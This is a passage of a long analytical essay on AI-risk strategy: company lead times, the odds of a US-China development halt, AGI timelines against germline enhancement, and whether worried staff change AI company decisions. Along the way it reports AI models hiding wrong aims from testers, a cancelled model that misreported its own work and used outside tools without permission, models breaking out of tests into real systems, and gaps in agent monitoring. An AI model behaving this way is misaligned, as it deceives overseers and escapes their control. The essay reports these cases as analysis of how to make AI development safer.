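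In the draft, Greenblatt and Larsen also consider whether a responsible company should stop and let its competitors overtake it. It could then spend everything on safety research and offer the results to whoever took the lead. This would be an extreme version of Shlegeris's advice to responsible companies that have fallen behind. Greenblatt and Larsen think chief executives are very unlikely to agree, and that the new leader might not use the research. But they think it quite plausible that stopping will look like the obviously moral choice in hindsight.

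### Whether a few months could be enough

All this assumes that careful work over a few months could make a large difference. Many stronger pessimists think alignment would take decades. If the problem needs 30 years of research, a nine-month lead provides 2.5% of that time, so spending those months well changes little. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement put the chance of extinction or lost human control at 98% if the leading companies continue much as they have. A contributor to the same discussion thought alignment might be so far off that it was wrong even to aim at building superintelligence within a few decades.

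Kokotajlo is less pessimistic than that, but he doesn't think a few months would be enough either. He gave several reasons in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Like MIRI, he thinks a clever AI could hide the wrong aims from its developers when they test it. The developers would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps repeat some of their training runs with a different design. Safety measures also take time. He thought even ten years probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research.

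The usual reply, which Karnofsky shares, is that humans would have help from AIs. The first ones would only need to be safe enough to assist with research, not safe at superhuman levels of ability. They would then help to align slightly more capable AIs, which would help with the next ones. In Greenblatt's version, humans only need to ensure that the first AIs to take over the work are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so.

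In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, Shah compares using AI for alignment research to hiring people. Managers want to hire people more capable than themselves, even though a new employee could be disruptive or produce work that looks good only because the manager can't judge it. Shah accepts that these dangers are more severe with AI, but thinks developers should manage them in much the same way. The comparison explains why using AI this way isn't absurd, but it is less reassuring about deliberate deception, because a manager who makes one bad hire can usually fall back on other employees, references and the law.

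The helpers would also have to speed up research by a factor of 40 to fit 30 years of it into nine months. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that a billion honest AIs of human ability, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could solve alignment in a few years. But he was describing a world with a long international slowdown, and a few years is longer than any company's lead under Plan C.

Greenblatt and Larsen recognise a further difficulty. While humans are still checking the AIs' research, smarter AIs may not produce results any sooner, because people have to understand each step before they can rely on it. The AIs can work at full speed only once people trust them to work unchecked, but the research was supposed to justify that trust. Stronger pessimists expect the plan to fail at this point. More hopeful researchers think a few months of checked work could justify trusting the first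 group of AIs, which is a much smaller task than aligning a superintelligence.

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* makes a different criticism, about the number of things that must go right. It lists eight conditions for Google's April 2025 safety plan, which also relies on an early AI to help align later ones, and argues that the plan fails if any condition does. If the conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be 43%. At 80% each, it would be 17%. The real odds could be better, because conditions that depend on similar facts tend to hold or fail together, and because some have alternatives. For example, the plan might still work without an aligned early AI if misbehaviour was easy to spot.

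A pessimist who rejects the idea of AI helpers can still see some use for people inside the companies. Employees could collect evidence of danger that would help persuade governments to stop the race, if their employers let them publish it. Greenblatt and Larsen also want companies to use their AIs to develop better ways of verifying an international agreement. Neither requires anyone to solve alignment within a few months, but both help only if governments use the evidence and the tools.

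## How likely a halt is, stage by stage

For a halt to save humanity, several things have to go right in order. The leaders of the United States and China must come to want one while there is still time, and then agree on its terms. Inspectors must catch anyone who cheats. The agreement must last long enough to be useful, and researchers must use that time to make superintelligence safe.

If each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded, multiplying them gives the chance of getting through all five. The first two figures in the table below are only illustrative, but their product, a 10% chance of an agreement, is close to several published forecasts. The other three come from the AI Futures Project's estimates for Plan A, which is a slowdown rather than a full halt.

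| Stage | Chance of success if the earlier stages succeed | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders want a halt in time | 25% | 25% |
| The United States and China agree on one | 40% | 10% |
| Inspectors catch any serious cheating | 90% | 9% |
| The agreement lasts | 50% | 4.5% |
| The time gained prevents a catastrophe | 85% | 3.8% |

The result is about 3.8%, or one chance in 26. Perfect inspections would raise it only to 4.3%, because inspections already work nine times out of ten in this example. If leaders were twice as likely to want a halt, the result would double.

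### Whether an agreement would hold

*AI 2040* gives a secret project about a 10% chance of building AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040 without being discovered. Such a project would have only about a thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal. It also couldn't easily use the expert-level AIs that Plan A allows, because monitors would watch for anyone using them for AI research. Hamamoto reports the *AI 2040* team's calculation that a cheater would need more than ten years to turn the roughly 1.5% of chips that escape tracking into a decisive advantage.

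This estimate assumes that dangerous AI will keep needing a lot of chips, though better algorithms could reduce that need. One reader of the scenario objected that a world with millions of expert-level AIs would lose control of them within a few years even if nobody cheated. An author replied by asking who would build the superintelligence, since all legal research would be public and illegal research would be short of chips. The reader's objection is serious for Plan A, but it applies much less to a full halt, which wouldn't allow such AIs.

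The team thinks there is about a 50% chance that the deal will dissolve or become much weaker before 2040. One author put the risk at 35–40% for the first five years, which would imply about 60% over ten years if the yearly risk stayed constant. The two estimates are consistent only if the yearly risk falls over time, from 9% in each of the first five years to a little over 4% in each of the next five.

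That is plausible, since governments get used to inspections and build institutions around them, but the record is mixed. According to Hamamoto, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, compares it with earlier arms control. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before the last one expired in 2026, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years.

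Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. That may be too low, because Hamamoto reports that the authors' individual estimates of the risk of an AI takeover under the plan range from 19% to 30%. A pessimist of MIRI's kind would put the risk much higher. If ten years of slower development had only a 10% chance of leading to safe superintelligence, the total in the table would fall from 3.8% to less than 0.5%.

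Such a pessimist would want a longer halt, but an agreement is less likely to last that long. If the risk of collapse stayed at a little over 4% a year after the first five years, an agreement would have about one chance in two of lasting ten years and one in five of lasting thirty. Durability therefore matters more to people who think alignment is harder.

### Why the simple product is too low

Multiplying the probabilities for each stage gives the right answer only if each one assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. People often estimate each stage separately, based on how things look today, and the result is wrong when one cause affects several stages.

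Multiplying the average chances of success at each stage can understate the chance of a halt, because the same conditions can help at every stage. Governments scared enough to sign would probably also inspect more thoroughly and be slower to withdraw. For example, suppose there are two equally likely futures. In the first, an AI disaster has frightened both governments, and each of the five stages has an 80% chance of success. In the second, nothing has frightened them, and each stage has a 20% chance. The average for every stage is 50%, and multiplying five of these gives 3%. But the true chance of getting through all five is 16%, because it is 33% in the first future and almost zero in the second.

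Success at one stage could also make success at another less likely. A frightening demonstration of what AI can do might persuade leaders to control it but also make them keener to get it first. Leaders who waited until AI was nearly out of control would sign an agreement more readily, but inspectors would then face much more capable models and researchers would have less time. Someone who raises the product of the stage probabilities to account for correlation should therefore be able to name the common cause.

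The product also counts every broken agreement as a complete failure. But a deal that collapses in its eighth year may already have given researchers what they needed, and governments can sometimes make another. Hamamoto reports that Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, gave humanity a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover if Plan A is attempted from early 2029, counting attempts that go badly. Multiplying the probabilities of the last three stages in the table gives only 38%.

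Lifland gives humanity a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover if there is an agreement, and a 25% chance in an all-out race. If the chance of an agreement is 10%, there is a 7.2% chance that humanity gets one and then avoids a takeover. Some of that survival would have happened even in a race, so the possibility of an agreement adds about 4.7 percentage points (10% of the 47-point difference). Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, and anyone who shares Forethought's fear that a broken deal would lead to a faster race has reason to use a figure lower than 72%.

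Another way to succeed is for the United States to regulate its own companies before it has any deal with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, which publishes a podcast on law and AI, that he may regret having so little happen in the scenario before the deal. He now thinks domestic rules would be politically easier and would make an agreement with China more likely. In August, his team proposed several such rules, including a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable. According to Hamamoto, the team argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and from leaked American algorithms.

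A second path with an independent 3% chance of success would raise the total from 3.8% to 6.7%. But the paths are not independent, because a president who saw no need for a halt would probably block both. The second path therefore adds most when the US government is willing to halt and the Chinese government is not.

### What forecasters expect

In June 2026, 144 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree before 2029 to limit frontier AI development. The site's *Forecasting AI Futures* collection has two questions about an AI regulation treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development. This wording could cover a treaty under which governments only monitored what companies did.

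Manifold's play-money market *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* is the closest thing to a forecast of a halt. To count, a moratorium must be binding, cover frontier systems and have real means of enforcement, such as inspections or sanctions. The United States, China, the European Union and Britain must all adopt it, or a smaller coalition of major powers must commit to enforcing it against everyone else.

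| Event | Probability | Forecasters | Date of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI development (Metaculus) | 9% before 2029 | 144 | June 2026 |
| US and China are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development (Metaculus) | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 | 22 | October 2025 |
| US and China sign such a treaty (Metaculus) | 26% before 2030, 40% before 2035, 50% before 2040 | 26 | October 2025 |
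| Enforced international moratorium (Manifold) | 23% before 2034 | Apparently 9 | March 2026 |
| Plan A happens (its authors, reported by Hamamoto) | 3–15% | 5 | 2026 |
| Plan A happens (Kokotajlo alone) | 18% | 1 | August 2026 |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Forecasters may have thought a signature more likely than full membership because a country can sign a treaty without ratifying it. The deadlines also differ. A 9% chance over the two and a half years to the end of 2028 is about 3.7% a year, and that rate would give a 25% chance by the end of 2033. This is close to the Manifold figure, but the match could easily be luck because the market has so few traders and stricter conditions.

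Forecasters became less hopeful about an AI treaty during 2025. In January, 19 people answering Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 35% chance of a signed treaty before 2030 and 71% before 2040. By October the figures had fallen to 26% and 50%. With so few forecasters, a few newcomers could account for much of the change.

In a related Metaculus question from October 2025, 34 forecasters gave a 78% chance that if AI killed more than a million people before 2050, the policy response would still be insufficient. That is discouraging for campaigners who expect a disaster to persuade governments, though "insufficient" is very open to interpretation.

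In June 2026, 106 forecasters gave a 40% chance of American restrictions on computing capacity before 2050. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 2% a year, lower than the rate for a deal with China. The questions may define their terms quite differently, but the figures do not support Kokotajlo's view that domestic rules would come more easily.

The Metaculus and Manifold figures all predate the Hugging Face incident in July 2026. Kokotajlo revised his estimates after it. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed him for Lawfare on 3 August, said Kokotajlo had raised Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered Plan D, the all-out race, from 30% to 20%, and Kokotajlo did not dispute this. Plan A gained only three of the ten percentage points that Plan D lost, so the other seven must have gone to other outcomes, such as a slowdown by one company, American sabotage of China's projects, or a full shutdown.

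The AI Futures Project has also given a range of 5% to 20% for "Plan A (or something like it)", which is a little higher than the range for Plan A alone because the category is broader. None of these figures is an estimate for the halt that MIRI wants. The project's comparison includes Plan S among several possibilities under "Other" and gives it no odds of its own.

These percentages may understate the problem of timing. The Metaculus deadline falls a few weeks before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the two countries reach their agreement later that year, under the winner of the 2028 election. But Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that there was about a 50% chance that companies would have automated all AI research by the end of 2028 (Hamamoto). If he is right, an agreement in 2029 has about an even chance of coming after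 the intelligence explosion has begun.

### Whether leaders have come to want a halt

The events of autumn 2026 are mainly evidence about the first two stages. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi Jinping's planned September meeting in Washington. Few people would have expected that two years earlier.

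Xi has been more receptive than Trump, at least in public. In Washington he said that AI must develop under human control, whereas Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Such an essay can show what officials are allowed to worry about, and sometimes what they will do next, but it does not commit the government to anything.

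When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Trump has changed his mind on other subjects, but for now this is direct evidence against the first stage happening in the country with the strongest AI companies.

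The Sanders and Casar bill, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, is the closest American legislators have come to proposing a domestic halt, but it has not become law. The magazine *Reason* reported in November that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI systems that build better AI. That ban would still block the route by which most pessimists expect superintelligence to arrive, and it might attract more votes.

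The companies have moved further than the White House. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he was very encouraged by their employees' July letter on pacing AI development, which OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In a second part, he set out five things AI legislation should include and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #197*).

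Pacing means controlling the speed of development, so it is closer to Plan A than to the halt that MIRI wants. But the companies' support for it is still useful evidence, because business opposition is an obvious reason to expect leaders to refuse a halt. A president who wanted to slow down could now point out that some of the companies had asked for pacing.

### Whether Washington and Beijing could agree

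The September meeting produced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, and that the Chinese text describes the same forum as an AI dialogue. The name therefore does not show that the two governments had begun to negotiate about superintelligence. In both texts the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither text limits what anyone may build.

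Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends a dialogue in which each side would explain how it identifies and handles particular dangers. It describes this as "not a negotiation at all", though the talks might produce informal understandings. In 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, without making a formal agreement.

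The November meeting followed much the same pattern. Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest, but he didn't go into what it meant. The United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before they met (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks mentions this. The promise concerns military use of AI, so companies could go on building more capable models even if both countries keep it.

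A real negotiation would have to settle what each country gets. Some commentators on *AI 2040* doubted that any terms would suit both China and the United States. They thought China might accept equality in AI but would not sign a deal that made American superiority permanent, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. Plan A gives the United States 35% of the world's computing power, China 20%, and other countries the rest (Hamamoto). A full halt would avoid some of the argument about future shares, but it would freeze whatever lead the Americans had when it began.

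The two countries would also need to trust each other's inspectors, even if they did not trust each other more broadly. In one of the scenario's less hopeful branches, the talks fail because Washington will not let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Relations are still fragile enough to make that believable. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington would test the improvement in relations.

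Supporters of an agreement reply that arms control agreements often look impossible until leaders are frightened enough to sign them. Governments that would have ruled out months-long lockdowns in January 2020 had imposed them by the spring. Such reversals are a good reason not to treat today's politics as permanent, but many other crises have ended without one, so we can't infer from them how likely a sudden change is.

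If governments heading for a halt are twice as likely as others to start talks like the autumn's, the talks would double the odds of a halt. By this rough calculation, June's 9% forecast would rise to about 17%. But a president heading for a halt should also be less likely to reject global rules in public. If he were half as likely as other presidents to do so, Trump's remarks in Shenzhen would bring the forecast back to 9%.

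Binding steps would be much better evidence than talks that a government is willing to halt AI development. A government with no intention of stopping can easily agree to exchange views, but it has little reason to cap its own companies' training runs or let foreign inspectors count its chips.

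## Whether enhancement can arrive in time without a halt

Germline engineering has a delay that money cannot remove, because the children have to grow up. Benson-Tilsen estimates that the first could start work between about 2046 and 2056 if someone paid for the research now. His *FAQ* concedes that if AGI comes within 15 years, the technology is "almost totally useless" for reducing the danger. By AGI he means a system that can learn and invent well enough to improve itself, and that would probably take control soon after it was built. Enhancing adults would avoid the wait, but nobody has a method that would clearly work.

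### How soon AGI might come

METR tracks AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models managed about an hour in March 2025 and now manage up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, but at this pace that would shift a forecast by only about four months.

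A second METR report alarmed forecasters more. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The evidence is hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

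METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The same method gives only about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range. Kokotajlo, a co-author, had previously given even odds of automated AI research by the end of 2028. He and his colleagues therefore now expect AI to be able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

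Their forecasts had already been getting shorter. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Others reacted similarly to METR's report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, though many sceptics remain.

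The slowest prominent forecast comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June. It reports an April and May survey of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. If it did, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts' figures therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, or a hazard rate of roughly 2% a year.

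That figure is probably too low for the danger pessimists have in mind. The panel defined AGI as a commercial product that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a company might build an AI able to take control before it sold a product that good. The panel's forecasts have also been too slow before. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours in early May, while the survey was still open.

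The writer Ramez Naam thinks the fast forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with the tasks that AI completes inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times longer than those at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google. If the gap stayed at 33 times, real work would lag the benchmarks by about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's pace, which adds little time for children to grow up. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening. If AI is improving much more slowly at real work than at benchmarks, AGI could arrive much later than benchmark-based forecasts predict.

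### Benson-Tilsen's doubts about short timelines

Benson-Tilsen objects to being confident that AGI is near, such as by giving it a more than 80% chance within 15 years, which would mean a hazard rate of just over 10% a year. His first reason is that today's models are mostly skilled at things for which people have left plenty of examples. Humans still learn from far fewer examples and are better at coming up with new concepts. The models' rapid improvement may therefore have come from copying the results of human thought, in which case it would not show that anyone has found the other ideas AGI needs.

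His second reason is that he expects AI to do little for the most important AI research, because a shortage of code never held that research back.

METR's work on Anthropic, which concerns the overall pace of improvement, makes the second reason harder to accept. Anthropic could hardly have doubled that pace if AI were speeding up only unimportant work. Benson-Tilsen could reply that METR measured the improvement with benchmarks, which may reward the kind of skill that models can copy.

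METR's tests of judgement give some support to the first reason. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble the thinking he expects AGI to require, which is careful and cannot be checked quickly.

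But other evidence suggests that models can do more than copy. In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cited a preliminary finding that one of Anthropic's models matched human experts in research taste (the ability to tell which experiments are worth running), at least where someone could check the answer. A reader of the *FAQ* pointed out that training by trial and error can give models skills that the people who set the tasks don't have.

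The same reader suggested an outcome between the fast and slow forecasts. Within a few years, AI might be able to build its own successors without human help, but each round would take as long as training a new model. AI could then take many more years to learn to improve itself quickly. That would leave enhancement more time than Kokotajlo expects, though Benson-Tilsen thought such a process would still be frightening.

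The evidence from 2026 makes a low hazard rate for the next few years harder to defend. It is much less informative about the 2040s, and someone who expects AGI by 2028 should still accept that Benson-Tilsen could be right.

### What ten years would be worth

Benson-Tilsen argues that speeding up enhancement is valuable even if it will probably come too late. Suppose enhanced people would end the danger from AGI in 50 years, and extra work now could shorten that to 40. The extra work saves humanity if AGI would have arrived between those two dates. If AGI's arrival has a constant yearly hazard rate h, the chance of that is (1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that AGI kills everyone if it arrives before enhanced people can end the danger, and that they succeed if it doesn't.

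The *FAQ* gives results for hazard rates of 5% and 10%. The other two rows below and the last column are illustrative additions. The last column uses dates closer to when Benson-Tilsen hopes the technology will arrive.

| Yearly hazard | AGI as likely as not within | Chance of no AGI by year 40 | Gain from rescue in year 40 rather than 50 | Gain from rescue in year 25 rather than 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
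| 2% | 35 years | 45% | 8.2 points | 11 points |
| 5% | 14 years | 13% | 5.2 points | 11 points |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.5% | 1.0 point | 4.7 points |
| 20% | 4 years | 0.01% | 0.01 points | 0.3 points |

At a 5% hazard, the ten years add about five percentage points to the chance of survival, even though AGI will probably arrive long before either date. Few projects can plausibly offer that much. At 10%, they still add about one point, which Benson-Tilsen rightly calls very valuable.

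At 20% the benefit is almost gone, and Lifland and colleagues give a higher figure, 35–65%, for 2027 alone. Someone who is sure their estimate is right has almost no reason to fund germline engineering unless something slows AI down.

Few people should be that sure. Take someone who puts 90% probability on a hazard of 20% a year and 10% on a hazard of 5%. Moving the rescue from year 50 to year 40 raises their estimated chance of surviving until it arrives by about half a percentage point. Nearly all of that gain comes from the possibility that they are wrong about timelines.

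### What a halt adds

A halt would also make the ten years worth much more. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the hazard would be 2% for the whole period with a halt and 20% without one. The ten years would then be worth about 8.2 points with the halt and 0.01 without it. If the chance of such a halt is 5%, the expected gain is 0.42 points (0.05 × 8.2 + 0.95 × 0.01), and about 97% of it comes from the case where the halt happens.

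The chance of a halt lasting 50 years may be well below 5%, since even an agreement signed by governments might collapse within ten years. If the chance were 1%, the halt would still account for nearly 90% of the gain, but the total gain would be less than 0.1 percentage points.

This result depends on enhancement being far away and on confidence in short timelines. If the choice were between enhancement arriving in year 25 and in year 35, a 5% chance of a halt would account for a little under two thirds of the gain, because humanity would survive long enough to benefit in more of the futures without a halt. For the person who gives the lower hazard a 10% probability, a 5% chance of a halt would account for slightly less than half of the gain, and the chance that AGI is further away than they think would account for most of the rest.

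The *FAQ* claims that if humanity has only one long-term solution, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as extending a halt by a year. This holds if AGI cannot arrive during the halt and the halt ends before the solution arrives, because the chance of survival then depends only on the number of years between the end of the halt and the solution. The table shows this for a solution that arrives in year 30, with a hazard of 20% a year once the halt ends.

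| Length of the halt | Dangerous years before the rescue | Chance of survival | Gain from one dangerous year fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.1% | 0.03 points |
| 10 years | 20 | 1.2% | 0.3 points |
| 20 years | 10 | 11% | 2.7 points |
| 29 years | 1 | 80% | 20 points |

A year that diplomats add to a halt helps as much as a year that biologists cut from the time enhancement needs. Each additional year helps more than the one before, so a ten-year halt does little for enhancement by itself, but extending a twenty-year halt by ten years would give it enough time. The two routes strengthen each other most when together they nearly cover the time enhancement needs.

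Even if an extra year of a halt and a year of faster enhancement are equally valuable, one may be harder to achieve. Extending a halt might require governments to keep enforcing an unpopular agreement, whereas a year's progress in stem cell research might need only more laboratories. An extra year of a halt would also help people working on alignment without enhancement, so it is worth more than a year of faster enhancement if humanity has other ways to avoid catastrophe.

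### What a halt is for

Benson-Tilsen supports a halt and calls it a top priority, but he asks, "what is a pause for?" He hopes governments could ban some AGI research but doubts they could stop all of it. He compares a halt to bailing out a leaking boat, which keeps the boat afloat for a while, but the hull still needs patching. Even if nobody used a halt to work on a lasting solution, it could still give people some extra decades of life, which is worth a great deal.

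Enhancement is only one possible use of the time a halt would provide. The case for combining a halt with enhancement is strongest for pessimists who think that alignment is too hard for today's researchers and that a halt could last for decades.

A reader asked why Plan S, the shutdown scenario in *AI 2040*, left out human enhancement. kman, the advocate who now doubts that adult gene editing could work soon, also thought a scenario that long should mention germline engineering. The scenario's preferred shutdown lasts at least three to five years, so it could end before Benson-Tilsen expects even a working method. Leaving out enhancement would make sense if it ended then, but is harder to justify for the decades-long halt MIRI wants, because the first enhanced children could be adults before it was over.

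Enhancement might also make a halt easier to get. Benson-Tilsen thinks that even a credible plan for enhancement would weaken the companies' argument that AGI is the way to abundance, and this could happen before any enhanced child grew up. He doesn't expect the effect to be large, because many people who build AI want money or status and would find another justification.

### When the two routes compete

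The higher the hazard people expect without a halt, the more enhancement depends on one. If a halt would bring the hazard down to 2%, it would make the ten-year speed-up about 1.6 times as valuable for someone who otherwise expects 5%, about 8 times as valuable for someone who expects 10%, and almost 700 times as valuable for someone who expects 20%. Someone who accepts the expert panel's forecast already expects about 2%. For them, a halt might make faster enhancement slightly less valuable, because waiting would be less dangerous.

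The two routes seldom need the same people, since a halt needs lawyers, diplomats and campaigners and germline engineering needs stem cell biologists. An alignment researcher who wants to leave the field may have to choose between them, as Benson-Tilsen did. He regrets not switching to enhancement a decade ago.

Halt advocacy and enhancement compete more directly for money. Benson-Tilsen points out that if every donor correctly judges another cause more urgent and gives only to that cause, enhancement gets nothing, even when a small share of the total would do a lot of good there. The two could also compete for public support. Some voters who would back a halt strongly oppose genetic enhancement, and campaigners might lose them by promoting both together.

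If AGI is a year or two away and there isn't enough money for both halt advocacy and enhancement, halt advocacy has the stronger claim to funding, provided the money could make a halt more likely. A halt that lasts a year longer can make up for starting enhancement a year late, but no amount of enhancement work could make up for missing the chance of a halt.

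## Whether concerned staff change what AI companies do

Shlegeris's ten worried employees can reduce the danger only if their company listens to them. OpenAI and Anthropic have now made enough public decisions about safety to give some idea of what staff can achieve. These decisions are hard to interpret because outsiders usually learn what a company decided but seldom who influenced the decision.

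### When OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model, shortly before its planned October launch. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) traced the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. The model could finish more work without human help than earlier ones, but it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

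This is the best evidence so far that safety staff can stop a product. But they were running tests that the company had already agreed to take seriously, which is easier than opposing its leaders. OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to release it, since few customers want an assistant that misreports its own work. The company cancelled the release but didn't stop the research behind it, and Mowshowitz reported that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

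According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had already paused some of its frontier training for two weeks that summer, after the Hugging Face incident, while staff improved isolation and monitoring. Some larger runs stayed paused for longer, and the biggest restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company now monitors everything its frontier models do, including their written reasoning, and requires them to pass alignment tests before anyone uses them internally. In October, METR and Redwood reported gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its own agents. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

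Employees must have done most of this work, and some had probably wanted to do it for a long time. But the company acted after a public embarrassment, and outside reviewers found problems that its staff had missed or failed to get fixed. The episode fits Shlegeris's advice to prepare measures that are easy to implement, because a company may suddenly want them. It doesn't show that employees could have got the same measures adopted without the incident.

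The number of worried employees doesn't fully explain what a company does either. Anthropic has long been known as the more cautious company. Yet Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic may have been right, but it had had incidents of its own. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that both companies paused some evaluations after models broke out of tests and into real computer systems.

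### Promises that did not last

OpenAI's superalignment team never got the computing power that the company promised it in 2023. Its leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Soon afterwards, former employees complained in an open letter that AI companies stifled criticism and retaliated against people who raised safety concerns, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*.

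This case is discouraging for anyone hoping to be one of the ten. Sutskever and Leike had seniority and a public promise, and they still couldn't get what they needed. But the case is more than two years old, and in 2026 a company that had broken up a safety team in 2024 cancelled a model based on evidence from its safety staff. The case also doesn't show that the team achieved nothing while it lasted.

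Anthropic has changed its commitments too. Critics say that it once implied it would not push the frontier forward, and that in 2026 it retreated from a promise not to release dangerous models. A defender of the company disputes parts of this history. The defender says Anthropic now commits to making a safety case at least as strong as its rivals' at any given level of capability, and to making a strong case before releasing a model well ahead of the rest. The defender also points out that Anthropic held back its Mythos 5 model for months.

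A standard that depends on what rivals do gives much less protection if the rivals are careless. Anthropic probably has as many worried employees as any large AI company, so the change suggests that staff concern alone can't protect a commitment when keeping it means falling behind. The policy could well have been weaker with fewer such employees, but nobody outside the company knows.

### One resignation

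On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that staff at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, and that staff at Anthropic had but raced anyway because they expected any rival that got there first to be less careful.

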